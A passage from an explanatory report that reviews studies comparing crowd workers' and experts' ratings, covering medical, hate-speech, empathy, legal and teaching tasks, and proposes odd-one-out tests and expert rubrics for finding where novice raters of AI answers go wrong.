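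These reasons don't show that clinicians care more about detail than about truth, because if both answers were accurate, clinicians had to choose on other grounds. "Depth and detail" also covers different kinds of judgment. One clinician praised an answer for considering whether the patient had psoriasis, a judgment that takes medical knowledge, while another wrote only that an answer was "a bit more detailed". The reasons also varied to suit the task. When clinicians wanted help explaining something to a patient, 60% of their reasons concerned presentation and clarity.

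The preferred answers were longer here too, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804 for the others. Once Wu and colleagues accounted for which model had written each answer and how it was formatted, length no longer had a significant effect, but bold text still did.

The clinicians took a median of 55 seconds over each comparison. Two typical answers total about 1,300 words, which most people would need around five minutes to read. Many clinicians must therefore have skimmed, unless they started reading while the answers were still appearing. If so, their choices may have relied less on their expertise, as the composers' judgments seemed to when they had to hurry. A separate question about harm might prompt clinicians to read more closely, although professional translators detected much of the gap between human and machine translation into German using only a simple scale.

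## Tasks where crowd ratings come close to expert ones

Laypeople usually can't check medical facts, but many rating tasks mainly require careful reading and a clear definition. On some of these tasks, a crowd's pooled answers match an expert's well. Most of the evidence for this comes from studies of social media posts or medical images, so it is only indirect evidence about how crowds judge a chatbot's answers.

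### Hostile comments on TikTok

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, asked German-speaking crowd workers to label comments on political parties' TikTok accounts. The workers answered two questions about each comment:

1. Does it refer to immigrants, refugees, foreigners or immigration policy?
2. Does it portray these groups negatively, for example through stereotypes or calls for deportation?

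A comment counted as anti-immigrant only if workers said both that it referred to immigrants and that it portrayed them negatively. One commenter wrote that they had been a foreigner for 50 years and had never been unemployed or received a cent. All six workers said this comment referred to immigrants but didn't portray them negatively. Someone who grouped comments by topic alone would have put it with the hostile ones.

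Someone Hakimi and colleagues describe as an independent domain expert then labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the workers' answers. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them (kappa 0.73), and on 96.3% of those where the workers had been unanimous.

The expert also agreed with individual workers (average kappa 0.65) more than the workers agreed with each other (0.47). Hakimi and colleagues use this to justify pooling their ratings, and we would expect it if workers make different mistakes. For example, if each worker is independently right 85% of the time, a worker matches a perfect expert on 85% of comments but another worker on only 74.5% (0.85² + 0.15²). A majority of three workers is then right about 94% of the time.

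However, the same pattern can appear when workers share errors. The novices in the earlier numerical model agree with the experts (71%) slightly more than with each other (0.8² + 0.2² = 68%), yet pooling their answers makes them worse on conflict cases. The two kappas also come from different sets of comments, since the workers' kappa covers all 1,200 comments that several workers labelled. The 88.3% is therefore better evidence for the crowd than the comparison of kappas, but with only one expert we can't tell how often two experts would disagree.

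The wording of the task seems to have mattered. In an earlier pilot, ten workers received the same written guidelines but answered a single question, whether the comment was anti-immigrant. Their kappa was 0.175, apparently because they disagreed about when criticising a policy becomes attacking a group. With two questions, agreement on the final labels rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 on a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha.

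But Hakimi and colleagues had also recruited new workers and dropped two of the eight, one for failing attention checks and one for agreeing poorly with the others. Dropping someone for disagreeing automatically raises agreement, so the new wording can't explain all of the increase.

An experiment with GPT-5.2 supports the wording explanation. Hate-speech detectors trained on a large set of GPT-5.2's labels beat those trained on the workers' labels, but only when GPT-5.2 also answered the two questions separately. A change of workers can't explain that difference. However, the test labels came from the same two questions, which may have given the two-question version an advantage.

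### Agreement on the easy tweets

Lan, Aljebreen and Dragut (2026), in *Why They Link*, had five crowd workers decide why each of 1,000 tweets included a link. The workers chose from six categories, such as promoting something or sharing information. The three researchers then acted as the experts and labelled 775 of the tweets. Agreement between their labels and the crowd's was a kappa of 0.79, even higher than in the TikTok study.

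They had chosen those 775 tweets because at least four of the five workers had picked the same category for each. The threshold may have been three, because the paper elsewhere counts the other 225 tweets as having no majority. Across all 1,000 tweets, agreement among the workers was low, with a kappa of only 0.216.

Workers tend to agree on easy tweets, and experts tend to find the same tweets easy. The 0.79 excludes the 225 harder tweets, which probably include many of those on which the crowd would have disagreed with the experts. If, hypothetically, the experts agreed with the crowd's most common answer on 85% of the 775 tweets and 45% of the other 225, agreement over the full set would be 0.775 × 0.85 + 0.225 × 0.45 ≈ 76%.

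The selected figure is still useful, because a developer can see where workers agree without consulting an expert. Lan and colleagues' result suggests that the labels workers agree on are usually safe to accept for this task, but it doesn't show how to handle the others.

Workers may have needed more context rather than more expertise to label some of the difficult tweets. Lan and colleagues showed workers the conversations around 83 unclear replies. The original workers then reached a majority on 80% of the replies, and five new workers did so on 78%. But tweets chosen because people disagreed about them often get more agreement on a second attempt anyway. To isolate the effect of context, the researchers would have needed another group to label the tweets again without it.

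This study also includes a real grouping task. Twenty-five crowd workers described in their own words why 2,500 tweets included links, and the researchers reduced their answers to 754 distinct descriptions. Five workers grouped the descriptions that they thought went together, making 17 to 31 groups each, and another five helped form the six broad categories. The researchers then used GPT-5 to improve the names and definitions.

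The experts were therefore labelling tweets with categories that began as novices' groupings. In translation, the error-marking forms instead give raters the experts' categories. Either arrangement could make the two groups agree more than they would if each used its own categories. No expert sorted the 754 descriptions, so the study can't show whether experts would have grouped them differently.

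### Self-declared experts

A crowd can also appear to match experts because the people labelled "expert" have little relevant expertise. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026), 73 people classified uses of "they" in Reddit comments as plural, generic (as in "if anyone calls, take their number") or referring to one specific person. Hartmann scored the answers against his own labels, which had a kappa of 0.83 with those of a colleague in linguistics.

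| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers who declared skills in "English language" | 41 | 68.5% |
| Other crowd workers | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students who did well in linguistics | 7 | 80.8% |

The self-declared experts did no better than the other crowd workers. Hartmann suspects that people didn't take Prolific's category "English language" to mean linguistics. The students did better even though English wasn't their first language, which suggests that choosing people by their coursework worked better than relying on the category. But with only seven students, their lead over the crowd workers was not statistically significant.

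Self-declared expertise can be more reliable when the category is less ambiguous. *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* (Rinner, Kittler and colleagues, 2020) relied on 1,245 raters to state their own education, and people are less likely to misunderstand a question about medical training. Still, when a study finds no difference between novices and self-declared experts, the reason may only be that the self-declared experts didn't have more expertise.

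Pooling ratings improved accuracy much more than self-declared expertise did. Individually, the self-declared experts and students averaged about 70% accuracy, but their majority vote was right 86.2% of the time. Each comment received roughly 13 of their ratings. If each rating had an independent 70% chance of being right, a majority of 13 would be right about 94% of the time, so the raters probably made some of the same errors.

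Hartmann was partly responsible for one error that many novices made. The instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many people called them generic, perhaps because these words take singular verbs. Their explanations led Hartmann to revise the categories. Only three of the test comments involved such words, so this accounts for little of the overall error rate, but it is a reason to read novices' explanations before discarding their answers.

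AI was a strong competitor here too. The best model, Kimi K3, scored 94.5%, and only one of the 73 people did better.

### Pooled diagnoses

Novices' pooled judgements have also been accurate on some medical images, where the task is to recognise a visual pattern. In *Distributed Medical Image Analysis and Diagnosis through Crowd-Sourced Games* (2012), players without professional training decided whether red blood cells were infected with malaria. Their combined accuracy on 7,045 test images was within 1.25% of an infectious disease expert's decisions. Together they missed about 34 of the 1,549 infected cells (2.2%) and wrongly marked about 49 healthy cells as infected (0.9%).

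The results in cancer research are mixed. *The application of crowdsourcing approaches to cancer research* (2017), a review, describes volunteers who were about as accurate as trained pathologists at identifying cancer cells in breast tumour samples. In another study, a crowd did not outperform medical professionals at finding malignant breast cancer in 569 biopsy images, but experts worked faster and more reliably on images that the crowd had already marked.

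A crowd can't beat an expert whose own answers are the standard, as they were in the malaria game. A fair comparison needs an independent standard, such as a biopsy result for a skin lesion. Five novices who are each right 75% of the time, independently, would reach about 90% by majority vote and beat a single expert who is right 85% of the time. Five such experts, also independent, would reach 97%. When a pooled crowd beats one expert, some of its advantage comes from having more votes, so it hasn't necessarily made up for its lack of expertise.

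Selection and feedback can improve a crowd in different ways. A quarter of the images each malaria player saw were controls with known answers. Researchers can use these to find the most accurate players and give their votes more weight, which changes the crowd's answer without teaching the players anything. If players also learn which controls they got wrong, they may start to recognise the signs of infection. They are then no longer quite novices at this task, although they still know little about malaria in general.

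### Judging empathy

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger gap between crowds and experts. Three experts, a varying number of crowd workers and several AI models rated 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and the other offered support. According to Kumar and colleagues, the crowd workers lacked the experts' formal training in theories of empathic communication.

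The conversations came from four datasets, each with its own set of questions, 21 questions in all. The table gives a version of kappa that treats near misses as partial agreement. The first column of figures is the median kappa for the three possible pairs of experts. The other columns compare the experts' median rating with the crowd's and with that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What the raters judged | Expert and expert | Experts and crowd | Experts and Gemini |
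|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Relevance | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Exploring the person's experience | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| **Median of all 21 questions** | **0.58** | **0.33** | **0.60** |

On four questions, including warmth and relevance, the crowd agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other. The method may explain part of this, because the median of three ratings is a steadier target than one expert's rating. On most questions the crowd's agreement with the experts was much lower than the experts' agreement with each other, and on 18 of the 21 questions the crowd gave higher average scores than the experts.

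In one conversation, the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One crowd worker agreed, but three others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more or showed understanding. The reply resembles a conflict case because its tone is sympathetic but its content dismisses the problem.

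Even after an hour of training, the workers who judged whether a reply explored the person's experience agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other. In another dataset, averaging about three workers' ratings for each conversation didn't bring the crowd up to the experts' level either.

For nine of the questions, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings of the replies from the people seeking support. The crowd's ratings were closer to these than the experts' were on six of the nine. The crowd may have better understood how a reply would feel to receive. Kumar and colleagues suggest instead that both the crowd and the support-seekers gave generous scores out of politeness. A measure that ignores how generous each rater is, such as a correlation, would help to separate the two explanations.

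### Experts and crowds in MultiPref

MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six AI models, provides a more direct test. Two people with a relevant graduate degree and two ordinary crowd workers rated each comparison, according to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025).

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of the comparisons, so even a rater who matched one expert perfectly would often disagree with the other. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too, experts and crowd workers gave the same label 76.4% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. In the remaining cases, only one group called the answers a tie.

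Jha considers this a large disagreement, but chance could produce a similar figure even if the groups didn't differ at all. Suppose all four raters come from one population, in which each person has an 80% chance of choosing answer A and a 20% chance of choosing B. If each pair agrees internally, the probability that the pairs choose opposite winners is

$$\frac{2(0.8^2)(0.2^2)}{(0.8^2+0.2^2)^2} \approx 0.11$$

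Jha's other dataset, MT-Bench, is also a reason for caution. In this set of conversations for testing AI models, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons selected in the same way. MultiPref's experts and crowd workers did so about as often, even though neither MT-Bench group was an ordinary crowd.

To judge the difference between the groups, we need to know how much people disagree within each one. Jha doesn't report how often the two crowd workers agreed, but the other figures suggest a limit of about 55%. The two experts agreed with each other on 49.9% of comparisons, and on 27.6% the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowd workers. If the crowd workers were at least as likely to agree when the experts agreed as when the experts disagreed, they agreed on at most 27.6/49.9 ≈ 55% of all comparisons.

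The public data include every individual rating, so anyone could calculate the exact figure. Two experts and two crowd workers rated each comparison, which gives one expert pair, one crowd pair and four mixed pairs. If the mixed pairs agree as often as the expert pairs, a crowd worker predicts an expert's choice as well as a second expert does. Agreement could be calculated this way for all 10,461 comparisons, not just the easier ones. It could then be calculated separately for comparisons where one answer contains a factual error, because high overall agreement can hide failures on conflict cases.

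Much of the disagreement in MultiPref may have little to do with expertise. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined a sample of comparisons on which raters disagreed, without separating experts from crowd workers. They identified length as a cause in 38% of cases and errors in only 14%. In one case, raters disagreed about how technical an explanation of Schrödinger's cat should be, and a physics degree doesn't settle how much detail a curious beginner wants. But Zhang and colleagues identified the causes themselves, so they may have missed errors that only a specialist would notice.

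The experts' and crowd workers' ratings put the six models in the same order. Jha estimates that switching from one group to the other would have an 86% chance of changing at least one position in a ranking of ten models. Identical rankings of six models are therefore weak evidence that the groups are interchangeable.

MultiPref may also understate the value of expertise. It recruited raters through Prolific and used their education to decide who counted as an expert. A graduate degree is better evidence of expertise than a stated skill in "English language", but someone with a relevant degree may still know little about the particular question being answered.

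### What the successful tasks have in common

The evidence is strongest for pooling ratings. In the pronoun study, pooling raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points over the average rater, and in the TikTok study the expert agreed more (by kappa) with the majority than with individual workers. The empathy results show that pooling isn't always enough.

Clear, narrow questions probably also help, but the TikTok study changed both the workers and the question. A better test would randomly assign workers from one pool to answer either one question or two. Narrow questions aren't enough on their own, since the empathy raters answered narrow questions about advice and dismissiveness and still differed from the experts.

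The evidence for screening workers varies by screening method. Selecting workers by self-declared skill did not help in the pronoun study. Hartmann also removed people who did badly on comments that required looking up the context, then kept the more accurate half of the rest. This group averaged 78.5%, but he chose them partly for their accuracy on the same comments used to score them. A fair test would select people using one set of comments and score them on another. Test questions and attention checks are common in the successful studies, but none of these studies compared randomly chosen groups with and without them.

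One conjecture is that crowds do well when the answer is visible, as it is with an infected cell or a hostile comment. The empathy study counts against a simple version of this. Practical advice is easy to see in a conversation, and the experts agreed strongly about how much of it a reply contained, but the crowd didn't match them.

The successful tasks may also contain few conflict cases. No one counted them in these studies, and counting them would require deciding in advance which features make a wrong answer attractive. Another possibility is that crowds succeed where novices and experts already group the items alike. Researchers could test this by having both groups sort the same comments, images or AI answers before rating them.

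## Teachers and lawyers: finding out how experts group cases

To learn how experts group comments, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (*IDEAlign*, 2026) asked them directly. The researchers showed experienced teachers three comments on the same piece of student work, some written by teachers and some by AI models, and asked which was most different from the other two.

### Teachers pick the odd one out

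For the mathematics comments, eleven teachers and two AI models read transcripts of four middle-school lessons and wrote notes on what the students seemed to understand. Ten other maths teachers, each with more than eight years' experience, then did 640 odd-one-out tasks on these notes. Thirty-two English teachers and four AI models wrote the rest of the comments, which were feedback on 18 student essays. Seven experienced English teachers did 458 tasks on that feedback.

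Everyone had instructions to ignore style, tone and length. The maths teachers compared the ideas in the notes, and the English teachers compared what each comment asked the student to change. The results therefore show how experts group comments when they know what to look for. As with the Wisconsin anglers, their default groupings might differ.

Here is an invented set of notes from a lesson on powers of ten:

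- **A:** Students confuse 10² with 10 × 2.
- **B:** One kid says it's 20, then his friend talks him into 100.
- **C:** Students count the zeros in 1,000 to find the exponent.

A maths teacher would probably pick C, because A and B describe the same mistake. Someone who went by tone would pick B.

If four out of five teachers pick C and one picks B, their choices become the probabilities 0 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.8 for C. Nam and colleagues used such distributions to test whether software groups comments as teachers do. They measured the gap between the teachers' probabilities p and the software's probabilities q with the Hellinger distance:

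$$H = \sqrt{1-\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}}$$

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. In this example, software that always picks C is 0.32 away from the teachers, and software that always picks B is 0.74 away. Software that gives each note a probability of one-third is 0.47 away.

### How well software matched the teachers

Nam and colleagues asked AI models to do the odd-one-out task five times for each set of comments. They also tested older methods that give each pair of texts a similarity score s, and turned those scores into probabilities. For example, the probability that C is the odd one out is

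$$q_C=\frac{s_{AB}}{s_{AB}+s_{AC}+s_{BC}}$$

The table gives average distances from the teachers' choices. An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, so a program can calculate how close two texts are.

| Method | Maths notes | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| Word overlap | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| A standard embedding (OpenAI's ada) | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| Best embedding, with or without adjustment | 0.650 | 0.415 |
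| GPT-4.1 | 0.541 | 0.374 |

GPT-4.1 did best on both, but the conversion to probabilities puts embeddings at a disadvantage. Suppose an embedding gives A and B a similarity of 0.82, A and C 0.80, and B and C 0.78. These similarities correctly make C the odd one out, but the formula gives C a probability of only 0.34, barely above the one-in-three chance of guessing right.

For maths, the embeddings do seem to have failed to capture what mattered to teachers. When Nam and colleagues adjusted them to remove what all the texts had in common, the distances grew. For essays, a different adjustment helped a lot. GPT-4.1 led with a distance of 0.374, but it did worse than the best embedding when they let it answer more randomly (0.444) or gave it extra information about the subject (0.455).

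Nam and colleagues suspected that embeddings are too sensitive to style, so they rewrote two of the maths notes more formally. The similarity scores from the embeddings they report then rose by 17% to 82%, while GPT-4.1's score rose by only 5%. This evidence is limited because it comes from one pair of notes. The rewriting also made both notes begin with "Students are debating", so they had more words in common as well as a more similar tone.

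### Whether the teachers agreed with each other

For maths, equal probabilities were on average 0.650 away from the teachers' choices, and this distance didn't vary between sets of comments. It is exactly the distance, √(1 − √(1/3)), that results when everyone who sees a set picks the same comment. The most likely explanation is that only one teacher judged each set, in which case the maths data can't show whether a second teacher would have agreed.

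For essays, the average was 0.493, so the English teachers must often have disagreed about which comment was the odd one out. This disagreement may partly explain GPT-4.1's remaining distance from them.

The models did worse on sets that teachers found hard. For maths, GPT-4.1 picked the same note as the teachers 70.6% of the time on easy sets and 44.1% on hard ones, where guessing would give about 33%. Newer models may do better, but this gap is a reason not to rely on AI for the groupings where experts are most needed.

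The study had no novices, so nobody knows whether parents or crowd workers would have picked the same comments. The teachers also didn't rate how good the comments were. MultiPref has ratings from both experts and crowd workers but no groupings.

### GPT-5 sorts exam questions

In *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, Gerd Kortemeyer, a co-author of the card-sorting study by Wolf and colleagues, reports giving GPT-5 a version of the original physics experiment. He uploaded 60 multiple-choice questions from two of his old final exams and asked GPT-5 to sort them by how similar their solutions were. It produced 18 categories, such as "Momentum & collisions" and "Circuits", and left out one question. One category contained a single question that involved no physics.

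Kortemeyer concludes that a novice would not sort the questions this way, but the test was too easy to establish that. Someone who knew no physics could put many of the circuit questions in one pile only because they mention circuits or capacitors. A set in which similarly worded questions relied on different physical principles, and vice versa, would have shown whether the sorting followed the physics or the wording.

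He also ran the test only once, judged the result himself and did not have people sort the same questions. Even if GPT-5 groups physics problems by principle when asked to sort them, it may rely on other features when it compares two answers.

### The facts that change a legal answer

Lawyers often have to decide whether a new case is like an old one. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to use this skill to work out how AI should respond to legal questions. They collected 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum, and discussed them with 20 legal experts in six online workshops. The experts were lawyers from the US and the UK, plus two law students.

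The experts considered five ways an AI model could respond to each question. The model could warn that the question breaks its rules, refuse and recommend a professional, answer in general terms, answer with specific facts, or ask for more information. The experts chose the responses they thought appropriate and explained which facts had affected their choice.

One question came from the owner of a company that makes free mobile games, shows adverts and sells data about its users. The owner asked what the company's legal strategy should be. The experts said the answer depended on where the company operated, whether any users were children, what data it collected, what its terms of service said, and whether its advertisers collected data too.

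These facts are good candidates for deep structure because they help determine which laws apply. Feng and colleagues also used them to produce new cases by having GPT-4 vary what the advertisers did in the games question. In one version the advertisers collected no data, in another they collected data separately, and in the third they shared data with the company. The three versions describe nearly the same business but could require different legal advice.

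Changing the type of business as well would produce material for an odd-one-out task:

1. A mobile game for adults sells data about its users.
2. A mobile game for children under 13 sells data about its users.
3. A homework website for children under 13 sells data about its users.

A novice might pick the third case because the other two are games. An American lawyer would probably pick the first, because a federal privacy law protects children under 13.

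The experts named these facts as important in discussion but didn't sort the questions, so this doesn't measure how they group cases. People don't always sort by the features they consider important. The experts also heard each other's reasons, which may have made them agree more than they would have separately.

Two similar projects have the same limitation. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Cheong and colleagues in which seven workshops with legal professionals produced 25 such considerations. In *PolicyPad* (2025), nine experts in clinical mental health took part in 19 workshops organised by OpenAI and outside researchers. They began by sorting example user questions into categories. This is an expert grouping of material for AI, but the experts made it together, so it can't show how much their individual groupings would have differed.

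### Where the public comes in

Under the process that Feng and colleagues propose, experts identify the facts that matter and the public judges the responses. A crowd worker reads a case with five possible responses and scores each from 1 to 5 on three questions:

- How appropriate is the response?
- How likely is it to harm the worker?
- How likely is it to harm other people who ask the same thing?

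Developers could then use the scored cases as precedents when an AI model receives a new question.

This division of work makes sense for deciding whether AI should answer or refuse, because that depends partly on how much risk people want to accept. It makes less sense for judging harm, since a layperson may not notice that a confident answer cites the wrong law.

Schneiders and colleagues tested how laypeople react to legal advice. Lawyers and ChatGPT-4o answered the same 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law. UK residents recruited online then rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on each answer.

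| | AI advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden, first experiment (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source hidden, second experiment (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |

When people didn't know who had written the advice, they were slightly but significantly more willing to act on the AI's than on the lawyers'. When they did know, the difference was no longer significant. In a third experiment, 110 people could tell the two sources apart better than chance. Because these were different people, this doesn't show that anyone knowingly preferred the AI.

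The study measured confidence, and no panel of lawyers scored the answers for accuracy, so it can't show that people preferred worse advice. But one example shows what laypeople might miss. A council has rejected the metal fence someone is building and told them to put up a plain timber one. The AI advised complying to avoid possible fines. The lawyer explained that an ordinary fence needs no planning permission if it meets the rules on height, and that limits on colour or material may apply if the property is a listed building or is in a national park or conservation area.

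The lawyer's answer therefore depends on where the property is and whether it is listed, much as the answer to the games question depended on where the company operated. A reader who doesn't know these facts matter could find the AI's answer just as good, and easier to act on.

### Judging new cases by old ones

Novices might use experts' past decisions on similar cases as a guide. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) tested a version of this idea with 95 people. Members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments, and two groups of online workers rated how toxic social media posts were.

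Some decisions were based on written guidelines. For others, software showed the participant 15 similar past cases and how each had been decided. The participant marked which ones were good precedents, and the system worked out a verdict from those. Chen and Zhang counted a decision as accurate if it matched the community's recorded decision or the ratings of people with a similar background.

Using precedents increased accuracy by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points in four of the five groups. The fifth was AmItheAsshole, a community that judges people's behaviour in personal disputes, where the gain was only 3.3 points and could be due to chance.

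The participants also gave their own verdicts after looking at the past cases. In the four groups that improved, these verdicts were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on guidelines. So people may be better at recognising which cases belong together than at reaching a verdict. If that is also true for AI outputs, asking raters whether two answers are alike could be more useful than asking which is better.

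However, the past decisions themselves may explain much of this result. Even if nobody chose the precedents carefully, a system that copied the verdict on the most similar cases would also have information that the guidelines lacked. In AmItheAsshole the pattern was reversed, and people's own verdicts were 20 points more accurate than decisions based on guidelines.

Extending this method to law or medicine raises two problems. First, the participants were learning the norms of a community and didn't need specialist knowledge to compare the cases. Second, the software found similar cases using embeddings, which had done no better than equal probabilities at matching how maths teachers grouped notes. For a question about a children's game, an embedding might retrieve other questions about games and miss the homework website.

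Past cases are also limited in what they can teach, even when experts have chosen them. Caputo (2026) points out in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that several rules can fit the same precedents, and judges then have to choose between them on grounds such as justice or policy. A novice who sees that a lawyer treated two cases alike may still misunderstand why.

### A test for a new field

Before hiring raters in a new field, a developer could combine these methods to find out whether novices and experts group its cases alike:

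1. Ask experts which facts would change how they handle a case.
2. Choose three versions of an important fact and three surface features, and write a short case for each of the nine combinations.
3. Give novices and experts the same odd-one-out tasks, first without saying what to look for and then with instructions.
4. Have the same people rate AI answers to the nine cases.

Nine cases make 84 possible sets of three. The most useful are the 36 (9 × 2 × 2) in which one case shares its surface feature with a second case and its important fact with a third, as in the example about children's data. In each of these sets, people who group by surface features will pick a different case from people who group by the important fact.

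The two rounds in step 3 separate what people notice by default from what they know. If novices match the experts only in the second round, better instructions may be enough. If they still don't match, they probably lack the knowledge. Step 4 is necessary because groupings don't always predict ratings, as the tree experts showed.

The cost would be modest. The teachers in *IDEAlign* each did about 65 tasks in three to five hours, at $50 an hour, so paying the ten maths teachers cost roughly $1,500 to $2,500 in total. Their notes averaged about 140 words, and shorter cases should take less time.

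As with MultiPref, the developer should compare agreement between the groups with agreement within each one. If p and q are the shares of experts and novices who pick each case, the probability that an expert and a novice agree is the sum of p × q over the three cases. For example, if 80% of lawyers pick the adult game as the odd one out and 20% pick the homework website, while 30% of novices pick the game and 70% the website, a lawyer and a novice would agree 38% of the time, compared with 68% for two lawyers and 58% for two novices.

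| Pair | Probability of agreeing |
|---|---|
| Two lawyers | 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% |
| Two novices | 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% |
| A lawyer and a novice | 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38% |

Members of each group agree with each other much more than with the other group, so the two groups are grouping the cases differently. If the lawyers had split evenly between the same two cases, they would have agreed with each other 50% of the time and with the novices 50% of the time, whatever the novices did. Researchers can't use a set that divides the experts this way to detect a difference between the groups, which is why several experts need to judge each set. If people sort all the cases into piles instead, researchers can make the same comparisons with the distance measure from Wolf and colleagues.

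### Checking whether experts share one grouping

Cultural consensus analysis, which Medin and colleagues used with the anglers, can help show whether the experts share one way of grouping or belong to separate schools of thought. Agreement between pairs doesn't show this. According to *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024), Romney and colleagues developed the method to identify when agreement between people indicates knowledge, even if the researcher doesn't know the right answers.

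The analysis starts with a table of how much each person agrees with every other. In an odd-one-out task, two people who guess will agree one-third of the time. If two experts give the same answer on a share m of the tasks, their agreement after correcting for chance is

$$a=\frac{3m-1}{2}$$

Corrected agreement is 0 if two experts match only as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they always match. For example, two experts who match on 73% of the tasks have a corrected agreement of about 0.6.

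The next step is to find the single pattern that accounts for as much of the table as possible, then the pattern that best accounts for what is left. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the table it accounts for. If the first eigenvalue is much larger than the second (a common rule of thumb is at least three times as large), the experts probably share one grouping.

Four experts are enough to show how this works. If every pair has a corrected agreement of 0.6, the table is

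$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6&0.6&0.6\\0.6&1&0.6&0.6\\0.6&0.6&1&0.6\\0.6&0.6&0.6&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If each pair of four experts has an agreement of 0.6, the largest eigenvalue of their agreement matrix is 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8 and the others are 0.4, so the ratio of the largest to the second largest is 7. If the experts instead form two pairs, with agreement of 0.6 within each pair and 0 between them, the two largest eigenvalues are both 1.6. The ratio is then 1, because there are two equally strong patterns. Tax lawyers and privacy lawyers might produce a result like this if each group sorted the games company's problems by its own speciality.

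In the remaining steps that Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) describe in *Carefully Considering Culture*, each person gets a "competence" score for how closely they follow the shared pattern, and the group's answer to each question is an average that gives more weight to people with high scores. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that a high score means being close to the majority, which isn't the same as knowing more. If a developer pooled five lawyers with fifty novices, the shared pattern would mostly be the novices', and the lawyers could score badly even if they agreed perfectly with each other. Analysing each group separately first is therefore safer.

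Strong agreement among AI models can mislead. One study compared ten models with people in ten countries on questions from the World Values Survey. On science and technology, the models agreed with each other more than the people did, but their consensus answer matched the human one on fewer than half the questions. A developer who used several AI models as substitute experts might find that they clearly agree on a grouping that no human expert uses.

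Newer versions of the method can look for more than one consensus in the same data. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) presents a version that combines experts and non-experts and estimates where the groups differ. This could be useful when raters divide along some line other than expertise.

Crowd ratings are most likely to be wrong on conflict cases if experts share a grouping that novices don't follow. If experts don't share one, replacing novices with experts won't settle which answers are right, and the developer first has to decide which experts' approach suits the product.

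### Training novices to use principles

Novices can learn to group more like experts, at least in physics. In a 1992 talk, *Contributions from Cognitive Research to Mathematics and Science Education*, William Gerace described an experiment by his group at the University of Massachusetts in which a computer program made students analyse physics problems by principle before solving them. The students became significantly more likely to group problems by principle after fairly brief practice, even though the program gave no feedback. Gerace gives no figures for the size of the change. Mason and Singh (2016), in *Using Categorization of Problems as an Instructional Tool*, suggest having students work in small groups to sort problems, so that they learn to see the same principle in different settings.

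Both works are about teaching physics to students who were already learning its principles. A crowd worker who has never studied law would need to learn legal principles as well as the habit of looking for them. In the study of empathic conversations, an hour's training didn't bring crowd workers up to the experts' level of agreement.

Regular feedback may help more than a single lesson, but the evidence is hard to interpret. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of professional annotators for about a year as they wrote difficult conversations for testing AI. One group worked for IBM, like the researchers, and could talk to them directly. The other worked for an outside agency, which passed on the researchers' feedback. Reviewers kept 110 of 127 conversations from the first group (87%) and 173 of 251 from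 the second (69%).

Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the gap to closer feedback. But the first group also had more experience and earned an hourly wage, while the agency's annotators earned money only for accepted conversations. Both groups improved a lot after a trial round. The share of the AI's replies that annotators had to correct, which is one sign of a difficult conversation, rose from about 41% to 92% in the first group and from 28% to 71% among the agency's annotators. So even indirect feedback may have helped, although the researchers improved the software and instructions at the same time. The annotators were also writing conversations, which is quite different from rating them.

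### Rubrics written by experts

A rubric could turn what an expert knows into questions a novice can answer. Like the error categories in translation, it directs raters to distinctions they might not have made themselves. The questions could come from workshops like the ones with lawyers, since each fact that changes a lawyer's answer can become an item in the rubric.

A good rubric asks what role a fact plays in the answer, because checking only whether the fact is mentioned replaces one surface feature with another. For the fence problem, "Does the answer say that an ordinary fence may not need permission?" would separate the two answers, since only the lawyer says so, and a layperson can check this without knowing any planning law. "Does the answer mention conservation areas?" wouldn't separate them, because both answers do.

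In most of the groups in Chen and Zhang's experiment, written guidelines produced less accurate decisions than precedents did, which is a reason for caution. But those guidelines were general rules for a whole community. A rubric an expert writes for a single question can be much more specific, so the results may not carry over. A fair test would have novices rate the same answers with and without the rubric, and compare both sets of ratings with those of experts who hadn't seen it.

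Such rubrics also take expert time for every question, and they can miss errors the expert didn't expect, such as a made-up law in an answer that satisfies every item.

### Sending selected comparisons to experts

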